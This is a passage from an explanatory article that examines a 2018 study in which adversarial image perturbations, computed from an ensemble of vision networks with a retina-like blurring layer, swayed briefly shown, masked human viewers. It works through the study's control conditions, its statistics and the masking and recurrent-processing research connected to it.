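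Multiplying r_m by the number of pixels per metre gives the gap in pixels, r_pixel. The last step turns this gap into a cut-off frequency. One can treat any picture as a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some very fine. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-and-dark cycles it fits into each pixel, so fine stripes have a high frequency. Stripes are just visible when the eye can tell a light stripe from the dark one beside it, which makes r_pixel half a cycle. The formula is

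f = π ÷ r_pixel.

Elsayed and colleagues label the result "cycles per pixel", but their formula gives the frequency in radians per pixel, where a full cycle counts as 2π. In cycles per pixel, the same frequency is 1 ÷ (2 × r_pixel). A program that treated the formula's result as cycles per pixel would set the cut-off about six times too high and leave the picture much too sharp.

The table shows the steps worked through with d restored, a made-up α of 0.02, no limit β, and pictures 256 pixels on a side.

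| Position in the picture | Eccentricity | Smallest visible gap | Finest visible stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0° | less than a pixel | the finest the pixels can show |
| Halfway to an edge | 3.6° | 0.8 mm (1.3 pixels) | 2.6 pixels per cycle |
| Middle of an edge | 7.1° | 1.5 mm (2.6 pixels) | 5.2 pixels per cycle |
| Corner | 10.0° | 2.2 mm (3.7 pixels) | 7.4 pixels per cycle |

The finest stripes a grid of pixels can show are two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark, so with this α the blur would begin to remove detail a little less than halfway to the edge. The real figures could be quite different, because Elsayed and colleagues don't state α, β, the number of pixels per metre or the list of cut-off frequencies that the program uses in the next step. The picture size implies about 1,680 pixels per metre, if the layer worked on pictures of that size. Without the other values,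 nobody could rebuild the layer exactly from the paper.

### Applying the blur

The researchers blurred the whole picture several times, by different amounts, and mixed the copies. This is faster than computing a separate blur for each of the picture's 65,536 positions, and speed matters because the layer has to run on every training photograph and at every step of the attack.

The program starts with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each striped pattern is present. For every cut-off frequency f′ on its list, it multiplies the strength of each pattern by

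exp( −G² ÷ f′² ),

where G is the pattern's spatial frequency. A pattern at half the cut-off frequency keeps 78 per cent of its strength, one at the cut-off keeps 37 per cent, and one at twice the cut-off keeps 2 per cent. Reversing the transform gives a copy of the picture, Y_f′, with the same blur everywhere.

Each position c then takes its value from the copies whose cut-offs lie closest to the f worked out for that position:

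X_retinal(c) = Σ w_f′(c) × Y_f′(c).

The weights w come from linear interpolation. If a position needs a cut-off of 0.25 and the nearest copies have cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.3, each copy gets a weight of 0.5. The sharpness then changes gradually across the picture, without rings at the boundaries between copies.

Finally, the researchers cropped the result to 90 per cent of its width to remove artefacts at the edges. A Fourier transform treats a picture as though it repeated like wallpaper, so blurring mixes the left edge with the right. If they cropped the height by the same proportion, a network fed by the layer received only 81 per cent of the picture's area, while people saw all of it.

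### Why the layer must be differentiable

The attack changes the picture on the screen, so it needs the gradient with respect to that picture. A network's gradient goes back only as far as its input, which is now the blurred version. To extend the gradient through the blurring layer, the program must be able to calculate how a small change to any original pixel alters the blurred picture. It couldn't calculate this if, for example, the layer rounded its output to a few brightness levels, because most small changes would then have no effect.

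The retinal layer poses no such difficulty. Every blurred pixel is a weighted sum of original pixels, with weights that depend on position alone. The whole layer therefore amounts to multiplying the picture X by a fixed table of numbers, R, and the gradient passes back through the same table with its rows and columns exchanged:

∇J with respect to X = Rᵀ × ( ∇J with respect to RX ).

R removes fine stripes near a corner of the image, so strengthening them does not change the loss, and the gradient contains almost no such stripes there. The attack therefore relies on the broader changes that survive the blur. If the researchers had computed a perturbation from ordinary networks and blurred it afterwards, they would also have removed the invisible part, but the rest of the perturbation might no longer have fooled anything.

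Even with the blurring layer, the perturbation has some fine detail at the boundaries between regions to brighten and regions to darken. The attack keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and the sign jumps from plus to minus at those boundaries.

### The cost in accuracy, and how many networks had the layer

Networks trained with the layer recognised fewer photographs. Inception V4's accuracy fell from 80.2 to 75.2 per cent, so it made a quarter more errors, and the other designs lost between 3.5 and 5 percentage points. Blur probably caused only part of the drop, because the researchers had also trained these networks on the additional copies with reduced contrast, the crop removed part of each picture, and the comparison was mostly with public networks that other people had trained. The loss is still small, so most of what a network needs to recognise an ImageNet photograph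 seems to survive the layer.

The paper is inconsistent about how many networks had the layer. Elsayed and colleagues write in the main text that they placed it before the input of each network, but in their table of accuracies they mark only the five networks they trained themselves. Both could be true if all ten networks had the layer during the attack but five had been trained without blurred edges. Otherwise, five networks received fully sharp images during the attack, and their gradients could add fine detail at the edges that no participant would see.

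A picture that showed one of the two possible answers entered the experiment only if its perturbation fooled all ten networks. So every such perturbation contained enough coarse structure to fool the five networks whose input lacked fine detail near the edges, though it may also have contained invisible detail.

The results with upside-down perturbations are a further hint that much of each perturbation survived the blur. On pets, the five networks trained with the blurring layer classified 82 to 87 per cent of these pictures correctly, against 95 to 97 per cent for the other five. On vegetables, the ranges were 73 to 81 and 86 to 95 per cent. If the perturbations had consisted mainly of detail that the layer removes, the networks with the layer should have been affected less than the others, but they were affected more. This is weak evidence, because those networks were less accurate to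 begin with and may be more sensitive to any disturbance.

### Whether the layer improved transfer to people

The 2018 evidence for the retinal layer is another version of the cat picture used to illustrate the size of the ensemble. When Elsayed and colleagues removed the layer, the perturbed cat looked less like a dog to them. They took this as a sign that matching the eye's initial processing was important for transfer to people. But this is again their own impression of one photograph, and no participant saw pictures made without the layer.

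Five years later, largely the same team doubted that the retinal layer was needed. Veerabadran and colleagues used one again, but wrote that this choice "was not essential" and that they could detect no reliably strong increase in the perturbations' effect on people's choices. This is better evidence than a single cat picture, and it makes it unlikely that perturbations need the layer to influence people at all. It doesn't show that the layer was useless in 2018, because the remark concerns the networks for the later experiments, in which people could look at the pictures for as long as they wished. The layer assumes a gaze fixed on the centre, so it is of little use when viewers can look straight at a corner and see its fine detail.

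The random views in those experiments may also have made the layer redundant, because shrinking a picture largely averages away any pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. A perturbation that still works after shrinking must already rely on coarser features. The 2018 attack used no random views, so blurring could have made more difference there. A gain too small or too variable to count as "reliably strong" could still have been real.

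Training on blurred pictures might also help for a reason unrelated to invisible detail, because the network has to learn different features. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) proposed that networks rely too heavily on fine detail because nearly all their training photographs are sharp. They found that networks trained on a mixture of clear and blurry pictures were better models of human vision. If their explanation is right, training the five networks with the layer could have had a benefit that adding the layer only during the attack would not.

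Later studies also suggest that removing fine detail makes networks behave more like people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) compares networks with people on three measures and reports that low-pass filtering, which removes high spatial frequencies, brought networks closer to people. The first measure is accuracy on distorted pictures, which people usually recognise better than networks do. The second is whether networks and people make errors on the same pictures. The third is how often they go by shape when a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, which people do 96 per cent of the time.

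*Bridging the Vision-Brain Gap with an Uncertainty-Aware Blur Prior* (2025) matched recordings of brain signals to the pictures people had been viewing. Blur modelled on the fovea helped more than the other ways of degrading the pictures, and changes to colour or geometry alone helped only a little. In *Foveation as a self-supervision signal*, Maruya, Adeli and colleagues (2026) trained networks to restore pictures that were sharp in one random patch and increasingly blurred away from it. These networks later classified clean photographs better than networks trained to fill in blank patches.

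None of this work measured whether perturbations made with blurred input sway people more. A network that agrees with people more often on ordinary pictures can still have weaknesses that people don't share, and an attack can exploit them. Most interest in retina-like input has had other motives, such as efficient processing for *FOVI* (2026), a front end for vision networks that imitates the fovea. The 2023 remark therefore appears to be the only reported comparison of how perturbations made with and without a blurring layer affect human viewers.

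### What the layer leaves out

Elsayed and colleagues mention that the eye's sensitivity to colour is uneven, but their blurring layer does not account for this. Colour vision depends on cones, the receptors that work in good light. *Computational origins of shape perception* gives their density as at least 150,000 per square millimetre at the centre of the retina and about 6,000 at 1.5 millimetres from the centre, or roughly 5 degrees of visual angle. The attack changes red, green and blue values separately, so it may have used some of its permitted change near the image's edges on colour differences that participants barely noticed.

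*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a more complete layer called R-Blur, which first adds random noise to imitate the irregular firing of the eye's receptors. It then makes a colour copy and a grey copy of the picture, blurs each according to how sharply people see colour or brightness at each distance from the centre of gaze, and combines them. R-Blur was designed to make networks harder to fool rather than to find pictures that fool people.

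Even perfect acuity data would not fully describe vision away from the centre of gaze, because it is also limited by crowding: a letter that is easy to read on its own becomes hard to recognise when other letters surround it. The distance over which neighbours interfere grows in proportion to distance from the centre of gaze (Clark, Prahalad and Poletti, 2026). *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) draws on evidence that the visual system represents the periphery as a kind of scrambled texture, which keeps features but loses their exact positions. The retinal layer keeps every surviving feature in its place. A perturbation could therefore depend on the precise arrangement of coarse features near the edge, which a network would detect but a person might not.

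The layer also ignores eye movement. Intoy, Li and colleagues (2024) stress that the eyes keep moving even while a person fixates a point, so the receptors receive a changing signal from a stationary picture. Over 63 milliseconds these small movements shift the image on the retina very little, and the viewer has no time to look at another part of the picture. The omission becomes serious with longer viewing, because people turn the fovea towards whatever they want to examine. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) generates pictures from a blurred version of a scene plus sharp detail from the places where a person had looked. People judged some of the results to be the same as the original scene. To model a viewer who is free to look around, the 2018 layer would also have needed a record of where that viewer had looked.

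## Control images that separate a push towards a category from mere damage

The perturbations were visible patterns laid over photographs, and almost any such pattern makes a photograph harder to recognise at a glance. Elsayed and colleagues therefore had to rule out the possibility that the perturbations only degraded the pictures, so that people made more mistakes without anything looking more like a dog.

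When people can answer only "cat" or "dog", it is hard to tell whether a pattern pushes them towards the wrong category or merely damages the image. Suppose they recognise the animal in 80 per cent of clean cat photographs and guess on the rest. They will be right 90 per cent of the time. If an added pattern lowers recognition to 60 per cent, they will be right 80 per cent of the time, and every extra mistake will be "dog", the only wrong answer available. A pattern that made cats look like dogs could produce the same figures.

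If people respond differently to clean photographs (the image condition) and perturbed ones (the adv condition), the cause could be a push towards the target category or mere damage to the picture, so the researchers added two kinds of control image. In the flip condition, the photograph has an equally strong pattern added that hardly pushes the networks towards the target category. In the false condition, neither response button is correct, so damage cannot raise the number of mistakes.

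### Turning the perturbation upside down

To make a flip picture, the researchers mirrored the perturbation top to bottom and added it to the upright photograph. The mirrored pattern has the same largest and average change and the same mix of broad and fine detail. Each part stays at the same distance from the centre of gaze, so the eye can resolve as much of the pattern as before. The photographs' brightness stops 40 levels short of either limit, so no part of the pattern gets cut off when it falls on a lighter or darker area.

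The pattern no longer lines up with the photograph, however. Changes that softened the edge of a cat's ear now fall on the carpet.

The two networks kept for testing almost never gave the target answer for pictures with the flipped pattern. Elsayed and colleagues write that this pattern changed the networks' predictions on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images, but their own tables show that this claim is too strong. ResNet V2 50's accuracy fell from 99 per cent on clean pets to 93 per cent on flipped ones, and from 96 to 85 per cent on vegetables, though it never mistook a flipped vegetable for the opposite one. The flipped pattern therefore does some damage but almost never pushes the networks towards the target category, which makes it a suitable control for damage.

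People can only choose between two answers, so if the upside-down pattern hides a cabbage, they have to guess, and about half of the guesses will be "broccoli". They should therefore make some mistakes in the flip condition even if nothing pushes them. The condition measures how many mistakes a pattern of this strength causes when it doesn't line up with the picture. To show a push towards a category, the unflipped perturbations have to cause more mistakes than that, and they did in all three groups, though only narrowly for spiders and snakes.

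Each session mixed clean, perturbed and flipped pictures in roughly equal numbers, so tiredness and practice should have affected all three conditions alike. Each session also had as many trials for one category as for the other, which helps if any added texture makes a vegetable look more like broccoli. People would then misread more of the perturbed cabbages but recognise more of the perturbed broccoli, and the two effects would tend to cancel in the overall accuracy.

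### When the pattern covers the telling details

A NeurIPS reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper described the flip condition as a check on signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the strength of the photograph compared with the pattern on top of it. The condition is a good check on how much pattern a picture carries, but not on where the pattern falls.

A perturbation that lines up with the picture may cover the parts that tell a cat from a dog. The attack raises the odds of "dog" against every other label, either by adding signs of a dog or by weakening signs of a cat, for example by blurring the whiskers or breaking up the outline of the ears. The same perturbation turned upside down would leave the whiskers and ears alone, so people would make more mistakes in the adv condition than in the flip condition even if the perturbation contained nothing dog-like.

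Veerabadran and colleagues, whose 2023 paper presents the 2018 data again as its first experiment, accept that covered detail may explain part of the 2018 effect. They write that large perturbations may obscure regions critical to telling the two categories apart, and that the flipped ones may not. They also found that people with unlimited time still made somewhat more mistakes with the aligned pattern (13.5 per cent against 8.9).

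Covering detail can lower accuracy to about 50 per cent but not, on average, below it, because people who can't make out the animal have to guess. A fall that stops short of 50 per cent could therefore come from either covered detail or a push towards the other category. Accuracy on some pictures did fall below 50 per cent. In one example from the talk by Elsayed and colleagues, all seven people who saw a perturbed dog called it a cat, compared with two of seven for the clean photograph and one of six for the flipped version. Seven people guessing would all say "cat" once in 128 tries, but the researchers picked this example from hundreds of photographs, enough for a few such results to turn up by luck. Accuracy below 50 per cent across a whole group of pictures would be much better evidence of a push.

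The flip condition has a second weakness because two patterns with the same statistics may not be equally visible. In later work, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people judged pictures with the aligned pattern to be more distorted than pictures with a flipped one. That study used weaker perturbations than the 2018 experiment and flipped them left to right. If the same holds for the 2018 pictures, the adv condition did more visible damage than the flip condition, and damage could again partly explain people's mistakes. The team showed that perceived distortion did not account for people's choices in the later experiment, but nobody has reported such a check on the 2018 pictures.

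The left-right mirroring was meant as a stricter control. The top and bottom of a photograph often differ greatly, with sky or wall above and ground below, whereas its left and right sides tend to be similar. A pattern mirrored left to right is therefore more likely to land on the kind of surface it was computed for. It may even keep some of its push towards the category, since a mirrored dog's face still looks like a dog's face, while an upside-down one is harder to recognise.

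Neither kind of flip can show whether the pattern pushes people towards a category or only covers details of the image, because both flips move the pattern off the details it might be covering. A cat perturbed towards "sofa", which the 2018 experiment did not include, would be a better test. That attack would also have to weaken the signs of a cat, but it would not be optimised to add signs of a dog. If people pressed "dog" as often for these pictures as for cats perturbed towards "dog", covering would be enough to explain the mistakes.

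### Pictures with no right answer

In the false condition, neither of the available answers is correct. In a session about cats and dogs, for example, the participant might see an airplane that the researchers had perturbed towards dog, and would still have to press "cat" or "dog". Accuracy is therefore zero whatever the perturbation does, and only the choice between the wrong answers can change. Elsayed and colleagues counted how often people chose the target, the category that the perturbation was meant to suggest.

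If the pattern only damaged the image, people should choose its target category 50 per cent of the time. Making an airplane harder to recognise gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". Covered detail is also a much weaker explanation here, because hiding the airplane's wings and tail doesn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

Covering up part of a picture could still push people towards one answer if the picture resembles both. A fox has pointed ears, which suggest a cat, and a long muzzle, which suggests a dog. A perturbation towards dog could work by hiding the ears, so that people chose "dog" more often even though the perturbation had added nothing dog-like. This would still be a push towards a category, because hiding the ears would move people's answers in the direction the researchers computed.

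In each session, half of the false trials had one category as the target and half had the other. The arithmetic shows why this matters. Let b be the share of people who would press "dog" for a certain picture if the perturbation had no push, and let s be the extra share who choose the target because of the push. When the target is dog, b + s choose it. When the target is cat, (1 − b) + s choose it. The average is

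½ (b + s) + ½ (1 − b + s) = ½ + s.

The preference b cancels out, whether people favour "dog" because they like dogs, because the picture looks furry or because added texture makes everything look furry. A preference for one finger doesn't matter either, and the researchers also randomly reassigned the categories to buttons for each session. Pressing the wrong button by accident could only bring the result closer to 50 per cent.

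People chose the target more than half the time in all three groups. In the early version of the paper, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that this "partially" answered the objection that noisier pictures just cause more mistakes, and in the conference version they changed the word to "largely". The stronger word is fair as a claim that the perturbations can push people towards a category, but less fair as a claim about how many of the mistakes in the adv condition came from that push. The false pictures had somewhat stronger perturbations and contained no real cat to compete with the suggested dog. A push that sways people when there is no right answer might be too weak to overrule a cat they can partly see. The false condition shows that the perturbations push people towards the target, and the flip comparison shows that people make extra mistakes in the adv condition. Concluding that the push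 caused those mistakes requires assuming that it also works when one of the choices is correct.

### Whether cats and dogs just look alike

A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues thought people's answers might have matched the target because dogs and cats resemble each other.

In the false condition, resemblance between the two answers can't make people favour the target unless the perturbation pushes them towards it. If cats and dogs are hard to tell apart, a person looking at a perturbed airplane has less reason to choose one over the other, so the result moves towards 50 per cent. Resemblance may still make the attack easier.

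The reviewer also asked the harder question of whether the researchers had matched each starting picture with a target that looked like it. The calculation above used the same b for both targets, which assumes that the same picture, or two equally dog-like sets of pictures, appeared with each. Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee this. If every dog-like picture had dog as its target and every cat-like picture had cat, the two targets could still have equal numbers of trials, but people's answers would match the target most of the time even if the perturbations did nothing.

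If the pictures differ, the average becomes

½ + s + ½ (b_dog − b_cat),

where b_dog is the average preference for "dog" among the pictures perturbed towards dog, and b_cat is the same preference among those perturbed towards cat. Suppose people would call the first set dogs 55 per cent of the time without any perturbation, and the second set 45 per cent of the time. They would then choose the target on 55 per cent of trials with no push at all.

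### How the filter could create such a match

Even if the researchers had chosen each target at random, the pictures that passed the filter on the networks' answers could tend to resemble their targets. For example, the filter might keep a picture of a fox if its target was dog but reject it if its target was cat.

This bias grows with the number of pictures the filter rejected. It seems likely that nearly every attack succeeded and few pictures were rejected, since the attack could calculate gradients for all ten networks and change each pixel value by up to 40 levels. The bias also requires that people see the same resemblances in unaltered pictures that networks detect, which they often do.

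*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) shows that a match between people and networks can depend heavily on which pictures an experiment includes. The study used a different kind of adversarial image, with no photograph underneath. A program had evolved patterns from scratch until a network confidently gave each one a label such as "penguin". For each of ten labels, one group of people picked the most and the least convincing of five patterns, and other people then tried to choose the network's label from four options. They matched the network more often than chance on the most convincing patterns and less often than chance on the least convincing ones, although the network was equally confident about both. Because Dujmović and colleagues selected these patterns by how they looked to people, the contrast is much larger than anything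 a filter based on networks should produce.

The extra term is zero if every picture appears equally often with each target, because b_dog and b_cat then come from the same pictures. Any picture that passes the filter with only one of its targets must therefore be excluded. If the whole false condition consisted of pairs like those in Elsayed and colleagues' slides, the filter could not have produced the result.

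The written descriptions don't make clear whether each picture was perturbed towards both classes, giving a full set of pairs, or towards only one, chosen at random. The conference paper describes a random image perturbed towards "one of the two classes" and adds that each false image is perturbed towards either class with equal probability, which fits both readings equally well. The examples on the slides could come from a complete set of pairs or could be convenient illustrations.

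The researchers could have run two other checks but didn't. They could have shown people the false photographs without any perturbation and asked "cat or dog?", which would have measured the preference b directly. Or they could have turned the false perturbations upside down, which would have kept each picture's own resemblance to its target while removing most of the push. Such resemblance doesn't bias the comparison between the adv and flip conditions, because both use the same photographs, and a cat that happens to look like a dog will cause mistakes in both.

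### How specific the push was

When a network changes its answer from "cat" to "dog", it has chosen "dog" from 1,000 labels. Veerabadran and colleagues write that the first experiment in their paper does not establish that people's answers are as specific. Participants may have noticed only that a perturbed cat was a less clean example of a cat, and with two buttons they could not report seeing something else, such as a bear.

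The false condition answers the first of these points, unless the filter explains its result, because damaging a picture of an airplane does not make it look more like a dog than a cat. The main text of the 2023 paper does not discuss this condition, although most of its authors had also worked on the 2018 paper. It describes only the 2018 experiment's comparison with flipped perturbations, and the concession is right for that comparison. Someone who read only the later paper would think the 2018 evidence was weaker than it was.

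A person who sees something bear-like in the perturbed airplane will probably press "dog", because a bear is closer to a dog than to a cat. The false condition therefore shows only that the perturbation favours one of the two answers over the other, not that people would have chosen that answer from a longer list.

Another experiment by Dujmović and colleagues suggests that a longer list could make a large difference. One of their evolved patterns contained a bright orange curve, and the network confidently labelled it "volcano". When the other three options were random labels, people matched the network on 49.8 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When the other three shared the pattern's obvious features (for the orange curve, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp), people matched it on only 28.5 per cent. They seem to have used colour or shape to eliminate unlikely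 answers, without seeing a volcano. Even with patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike, people given such competing options matched the networks slightly less often than chance.

This applies more to some of the 2018 categories than to others. Cats and dogs share fur, ears and four legs, and broccoli and cabbage are both green and leafy, so a single crude feature won't often distinguish them. But one long curve is enough to favour "snake" over "spider". The shift in the false condition was largest for spiders and snakes. That fits the idea that people were partly following simple features, though with only three pairs of categories, the larger shift could have other causes.

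The later experiments used the paired design in every trial. In an example from Google DeepMind (2024), people saw two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards truck and the other towards cat, and had to say which was more cat-like. Both copies show the same omelette, so any resemblance it has to a cat cannot favour either. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked the opposite question about each pair. Someone who picked the less distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions, but people's answers changed with the question.

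*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, 2023) reports that images made with adversarially trained networks can shift what people see towards categories chosen in advance. The paper is the conference version of the study of these networks described earlier. Its result makes it more plausible that the 2018 images also pushed people towards a specific category, but the 2018 ensemble contained no adversarially trained network, and its perturbations may have been less precise.

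The table lists what each comparison can show. The last row applies to the 2018 experiment only if the pairs on the slides are typical of the whole false condition.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed and clean photographs (adv and image) | The photographs were hard to begin with, or the two categories look alike | Any added pattern would have caused the extra mistakes |
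| Perturbation the right way up and upside down (adv and flip) | The amount of added pattern caused the extra mistakes | The aligned pattern covered telling details, or was easier to see |
| No right answer, with equal numbers of trials for each target (false) | Damage without a direction, or a general preference for one answer | The pictures already looked like their targets |
| No right answer, with every picture used equally often for both targets | All of the above, including a resemblance between pictures and targets | People saw some third thing and chose the closer answer |

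## Showing the picture briefly and masking it

The clean, perturbed, flipped and false pictures all appeared in the same kind of trial. The table lists the stages of a trial, with times measured from when the photograph appeared.

| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| A cross marks the middle of the screen | for 500 to 1,000 before the photograph |
| The photograph replaces the cross | 0 to 63 |
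| Ten random black-and-white patterns follow, 20 milliseconds each | 63 to 263 |
| The participant can still answer | 263 to 2,463 |

In some sessions Elsayed and colleagues showed the photograph for 71 milliseconds, and in some they allowed 2,500 milliseconds after the patterns instead of 2,200. The buttons worked from the moment the photograph appeared, and only the first press counted. Answering quickly did not make the next trial start sooner. A trial lasted a little over three seconds on average. Participants completed between 140 and 950 trials, which at that pace takes roughly 7 to 50 minutes.

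A screen can change its picture only when it redraws, so a picture may stay up for a longer or shorter time than the program requested. The researchers checked this in a separate test with a photodiode (a light sensor) and an oscilloscope, and found that the actual durations were within 4 milliseconds of the intended ones. That error hardly matters here, because the doubts about the viewing time are about whether it should have been half as long.

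### A short look and a long time to answer

The experiment showed people each image only briefly, then gave them 2.2 to 2.5 seconds to decide what they had seen, about 35 times as long as the image was visible. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Elsayed and colleagues' paper thought this time covered both looking and answering. The mistake is easy to make because the phrase "time-limited humans" in the paper's title suggests people hurrying to answer. If they had been hurrying, careless decisions could have caused some of their errors, and the experiment would have revealed less about vision.

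The random patterns limited how long viewers could process each picture. The visual system keeps responding to a picture for a while after it vanishes, so a viewer can go on extracting information from it. A strong pattern shown in the same place stops this by giving the visual system something else to respond to. Vision scientists call the technique backward masking because the pattern (the mask) interferes with a picture that came before it. Nothing in the random patterns looks more like a cat than a dog, so they should not favour either answer.

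The same reviewer worried about people pressing the wrong button. Categories were randomly assigned to buttons, and the assignment could change between sessions, so participants had to relearn it. The paper describes no practice phase, so some mistakes seem likely, especially early in a session.

Slips can't explain the result, though. Suppose people hit the wrong button on a share m of trials, whatever the picture. If they recognise the animal correctly on a share p of trials, their recorded accuracy is

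(1 − m) × p + m × (1 − p).

If people slip on a fraction m of trials, the recorded difference between two conditions is (1 − 2m) times the real one. With slips on 5 per cent of trials, a real gap of 10 percentage points between clean and perturbed pictures would be recorded as 9. Since each session mixed the conditions, slips would have been equally common in all of them.

### Making room for a small effect

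Elsayed and colleagues give two reasons for the short display. The first is that a small effect on people's answers can be detected only in a task where they already make mistakes, and people with ample time make very few.

A formula that Zhaoping (2026), in *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, uses for two-way choices shows how much this matters:

accuracy = σ(S).

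S is the strength of the evidence for the right answer, and σ is the function used above to turn logits into probabilities. With no evidence, S is zero and accuracy is 50 per cent. If the evidence favours the wrong answer, S is negative and accuracy falls below 50 per cent.

An observer who is right 99 per cent of the time has an S of about 4.6, and one who is right 75 per cent of the time has an S of about 1.1. If a perturbation lowers S by 0.5 for both, the second observer's accuracy falls by more than ten points, from 75 to 64.5 per cent, while the first's falls by less than one point, from 99 to 98.4 per cent.

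An accuracy near 99 per cent varies less by chance, but not nearly enough to make up for the smaller drop. For the drop to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), the first observer would need about 2,600 trials in each condition and the second about 150. No participant completed even 1,300 trials in total.

Shortening the display improves the measurement only up to a point, because people who see almost nothing of the photograph also see almost nothing of the perturbation, and they guess in every condition. The display should leave people unsure while still letting them see some of the image. A display of 63 milliseconds did this, since accuracy on clean photographs was clearly below 100 per cent and clearly above chance.

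Other ways of making the task harder, such as lowering the contrast, could have served the same purpose. The false condition didn't need a harder task. Neither answer was correct, so even a viewer with unlimited time could not be confident of a right answer and could be swayed. Measurement is therefore a reason for a short display only when comparing clean, perturbed and flipped pictures.

### Leaving less time for feedback

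The other reason is that, in theory, a glimpse leaves the brain little time for recurrent processing. If so, perturbations computed from feedforward networks should be more likely to affect someone who sees the picture only briefly.

The measurement argument holds even if this theory is wrong. If sideways and feedback signals were fully active within 63 milliseconds, people would still make mistakes on clean photographs, and the arithmetic above would still apply. Any shift in their answers towards the networks' target would be just as real, though it would have happened in a brain using all of its connections.

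Elsayed and colleagues interpreted their results as showing that their perturbations fool people in a hurry but generally not people with unlimited time. They suggest that recurrent processing therefore helps to protect human vision, and that security researchers should study it as a defence for machines. The ceiling on accuracy could also explain the difference. An observer who is right 99 per cent of the time will look almost immune to a perturbation that lowers a hurried observer's accuracy by ten percentage points, even if its effect is just as strong and recurrent processing does nothing to weaken it.

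Another NeurIPS reviewer called the time limit a strong assumption, and added that people generally see the world without one. The first reviewer asked how people would do with more or less time. The researchers could not answer this from their experiment, because 63 and 71 milliseconds are too close together to compare, and they masked every picture. Without brief, unmasked trials, they also could not tell how many mistakes came from the mask and how many from the short display.

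To support the theory, the paper cites a 2014 study by Potter and colleagues in which people could detect the meaning of pictures shown for 13 milliseconds each. People in the 2018 experiment had 63 milliseconds, about five times as long. That might be enough time for much more than the first pass, even if 13 milliseconds is not.

How much feedback can contribute to processing the picture depends on how soon it arrives. The mask's signals follow the picture's through the visual areas about 63 milliseconds later. Feedback that returns to an early area within that time can affect the area's response to the picture, but by then any later feedback arrives while the area is responding to the mask. The time signals take to reach a later area and come back therefore matters more than the total time from eye to recognition.

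Some of these loops are fast. Zhaoping collects estimates of the delay of feedback to the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eye first enter the cortex. The estimates come from several methods, including electrodes in the brain and magnetic pulses applied to the head, and range from about 10 to 40 milliseconds. Other loops are slow. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, cite evidence that feedback from the front of the brain becomes prominent only after about 200 milliseconds, while the first signals reach the higher visual areas after about 100. In the 2018 experiment, the mask's signals would have reached those areas at about 160 milliseconds, before this feedback became prominent. On these figures, the mask should have interrupted the slow loops but arrived too late to interrupt many of the fast ones.

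### What a mask interrupts

Most of the evidence that masking leaves the first pass of visual processing intact comes from comparing easy pictures with hard ones. Rajaei and colleagues used pictures of camels, deer, cars and motorcycles, with none, 60 per cent or 80 per cent of the object covered by black discs. Sixteen people saw each picture for 34 milliseconds and pressed one of four keys to name the object. On half the trials, a mask appeared 51 milliseconds after the picture first appeared. The mask made people significantly worse at naming partly covered objects but had no significant effect when the whole object was visible.

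Brain recordings from another 15 people gave the same pattern. The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which picks up the weak magnetic fields of active brain cells, and trained a program to tell from these signals which object a person was looking at. For fully visible objects, the program did best at 139 milliseconds, with or without a mask. With 60 per cent of the object covered, it did best at 199 milliseconds, and the mask removed this late peak. Rajaei and colleagues conclude that the first pass is enough for a fully visible object, and that recurrent processing must help when part of the object is hidden.

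*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) covers a wider range of difficulties. The 218 online participants left after exclusions saw each picture for 50 milliseconds and then sorted it into one of eight categories. The pictures were either plain or altered in one of 16 ways, with cluttered backgrounds, missing parts, covered parts or scrambled detail. Masking significantly lowered accuracy on the eight hardest kinds of picture but had no significant effect on the nine easiest.

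This fits the theory behind the 2018 experiment quite well. A perturbation that breaks up the outline of a cat's ear makes the photograph harder to recognize, somewhat as clutter or a black disc does. If recurrent processing normally repairs such damage, a mask that interrupts this processing should make people more susceptible to the perturbation.

But the finding for easy pictures is open to the same objection as an experiment on people with unlimited time. Maniquet and colleagues defined easy pictures as those people got right more than 90 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for a loss to show. By the formula above, a mask that lowers accuracy on a hard picture from 80 to 70 per cent would lower it on an easy one from 95 to about 92 per cent. A loss that small could easily fail to reach significance with only nine kinds of picture to average over, so the masks may have interfered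 equally with easy and hard pictures.

Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, did find that people identified objects in plain view less accurately when the mask came sooner. They showed 24 photographs of everyday objects for 17 milliseconds each, and started the mask either 34 or 617 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. Asked which of two photographs they had just seen, people were right 79 per cent of the time with the early mask and 88 per cent with the late one.

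This study mainly aimed to use the two masks to separate recurrent from feedforward processing in the brain. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 people to see when processing happened, and scanned blood flow in the brains of 27 to see where. As in the earlier study, they trained a program to tell from the recordings which object a person had seen. The late mask leaves recurrent processing undisturbed for more than half a second, so they attributed the differences between the two conditions to recurrent processing.

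For about the first 100 milliseconds, the program did equally well with either mask. From 110 milliseconds it did better with the late mask, and the gap was widest at 230 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues also trained the program on one mask condition and tested it on the other, which works only if the brain represents an object in the same way in both. From about 120 milliseconds, the program did much worse on this test than when it was trained and tested on the same condition. Recurrent processing therefore seems to change how the brain represents an object, as well as how strongly.

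They also compared the brain activity with each layer of AlexNet to judge how complex the features in each brain area were. With the early mask, activity in the lateral occipital complex, an object-sensitive area, most resembled a middle layer of the network. With the late mask, it most resembled the last layer, and the match with the deeper layers was stronger.

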